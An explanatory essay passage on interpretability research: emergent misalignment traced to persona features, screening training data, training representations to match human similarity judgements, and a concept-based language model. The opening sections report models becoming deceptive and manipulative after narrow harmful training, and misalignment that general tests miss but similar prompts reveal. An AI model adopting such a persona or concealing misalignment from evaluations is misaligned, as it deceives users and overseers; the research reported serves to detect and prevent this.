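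*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin of such features in four open models. Harmful training strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and the personas people use to get around safety rules, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering an ordinary model with a single feature caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned, and single-feature steering could also bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

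This makes the concept look familiar. People also infer character from single acts, as in the old legal maxim that a witness who is false in one thing is false in everything. People also excuse an act done for a good purpose, as the models seem to do with code for a security course. A model trained on many stories about villains could have learned from them that someone who secretly sabotages a program may lie about other things too.

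The model's category may still differ from the human idea of a villain. Most people don't regard sarcasm as a sign of wickedness, and they distinguish a careless programmer or a reckless skydiver from a villain. The web search can't show whether the categories match, because matching any feature against human writing will turn up human themes. Researchers could instead show people the narrow training examples and ask them to predict which other answers would change. If people using the label "a villain wrote this" predicted the changes well, the label would be good. Systematic mistakes would show where the model's category goes beyond the label.

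Researchers were surprised mainly by how readily the model applied the concept to itself. They had trained it on examples of bad code, and it became worse in general. Soligo and colleagues, whom *Knowingly Wrong* cites, argue that this happens because the broad change is easier to find in training than one limited to the subject of the examples. A developer could therefore understand the model's concept well and still fail to foresee that training on narrow examples would lead the model to apply it.

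Knowing the concept does help developers watch for it. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Chen and colleagues propose measuring how far a set of training examples points along directions for undesirable traits, so developers can reject suspicious data before using it. Testing the finished model is less reliable. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in harmless data, or training on it afterwards, could hide the misalignment from general tests, but it still appeared on prompts that resembled the harmful examples.

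### Training representations to match human judgements

Developers can also try to change the model's categories instead of working around them. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues trained vision models' representations to better match human judgements of similarity, at levels ranging from broad categories to finer distinctions.

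A common source of such judgements is the odd-one-out task. If people see a cat, a dog and a car and pick out the car, they have judged the cat and the dog to be the most similar pair. A model's similarities s can be turned into a probability of making the same choice:

P(car is odd) = e^s(cat, dog) / [e^s(cat, dog) + e^s(cat, car) + e^s(dog, car)].

Suppose a model rates the similarity of cat and dog at 1, cat and car at 0, and dog and car at 2, perhaps because its training photos often show dogs in cars. It picks the car as the odd one out only 24% of the time. Training on people's choices would raise the cat-dog rating and lower the dog-car rating. If those ratings reached 4 and 1, the model would pick the car 94% of the time.

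Developers applying this to language models would have to choose whose judgements to use, since Marti and colleagues found that two people agreed only half the time on such comparisons. Even after training changes the similarities that developers measure, the old groupings could survive in other parts of the activations, which later layers may rely on. Developers could steer the trained model to test whether its behaviour now depends on the more human-like arrangement.

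### A model built from named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, describes a language model with human categories built in from the start. To create a list of categories, Guide Labs used its Atlas system to extract hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents and merge them into more than 33,000 concepts. A trained annotator then labelled passages with these concepts across more than a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic writing.

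The resulting model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Just before it chooses its words, the activation passes through a module that splits it into contributions from concepts. Because these contributions simply add up, anyone can see exactly how much each one raised or lowered a word's score. In an invented example, the score for "guilty" might be

4.0 = 2.0 (criminal law) + 0.5 (news reports) + 1.5 (unnamed content).

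Removing the criminal law concept would lower the score to 2.0. Developers can strengthen or weaken a concept in the same way, without searching for a steering vector afterwards.

The names need a separate test, even though the sum is exact. Guide Labs had human annotators assess a sample of the concept library, and analysed how far they agreed and whether the concepts were coherent. It also scored how well the concepts' learned embeddings matched their labels. A study of the library can show that people find "criminal law" a sensible name for a group of passages, but it can't by itself show that the component with that name responds only to criminal law. The component learns from the annotator's labels, and if most passages about criminal law also mention courts, it may respond to any court case, just as Klein's probes for good service responded to food. A stricter test would be to give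 people only a concept's name, strengthen the concept in the model, and ask them to predict how the model's answers will change.

The concept module appears to reduce performance only modestly. Guide Labs trained models with and without it, over a roughly thousandfold range of computing power, and found a small drop that didn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B's average score on standard benchmarks was within about 10% of the averages for similarly sized open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because that gap also reflects Steerling-8B's lesser training, the comparison with and without the module is a better measure of the module's effect.

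No list can cover everything useful for predicting text, so the design has a separate channel for what the 33,000 named concepts leave out, and training pushes the named and unnamed parts to represent different things. Guide Labs reports that larger models separated the two more cleanly and relied more on the named concepts for their predictions. We can infer little from this about whether models would move towards human categories without being trained to, because Guide Labs trained these models to use its categories, and larger models are generally better at whatever they are trained to do.

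The unnamed channel may be more informative on that point. Much of it could be familiar material that Atlas missed, such as rare topics or details of grammar. But it should contain fewer familiar concepts than an ordinary model's activations, which would make it a good place to look for patterns that affect the output but that people can't learn to recognise.
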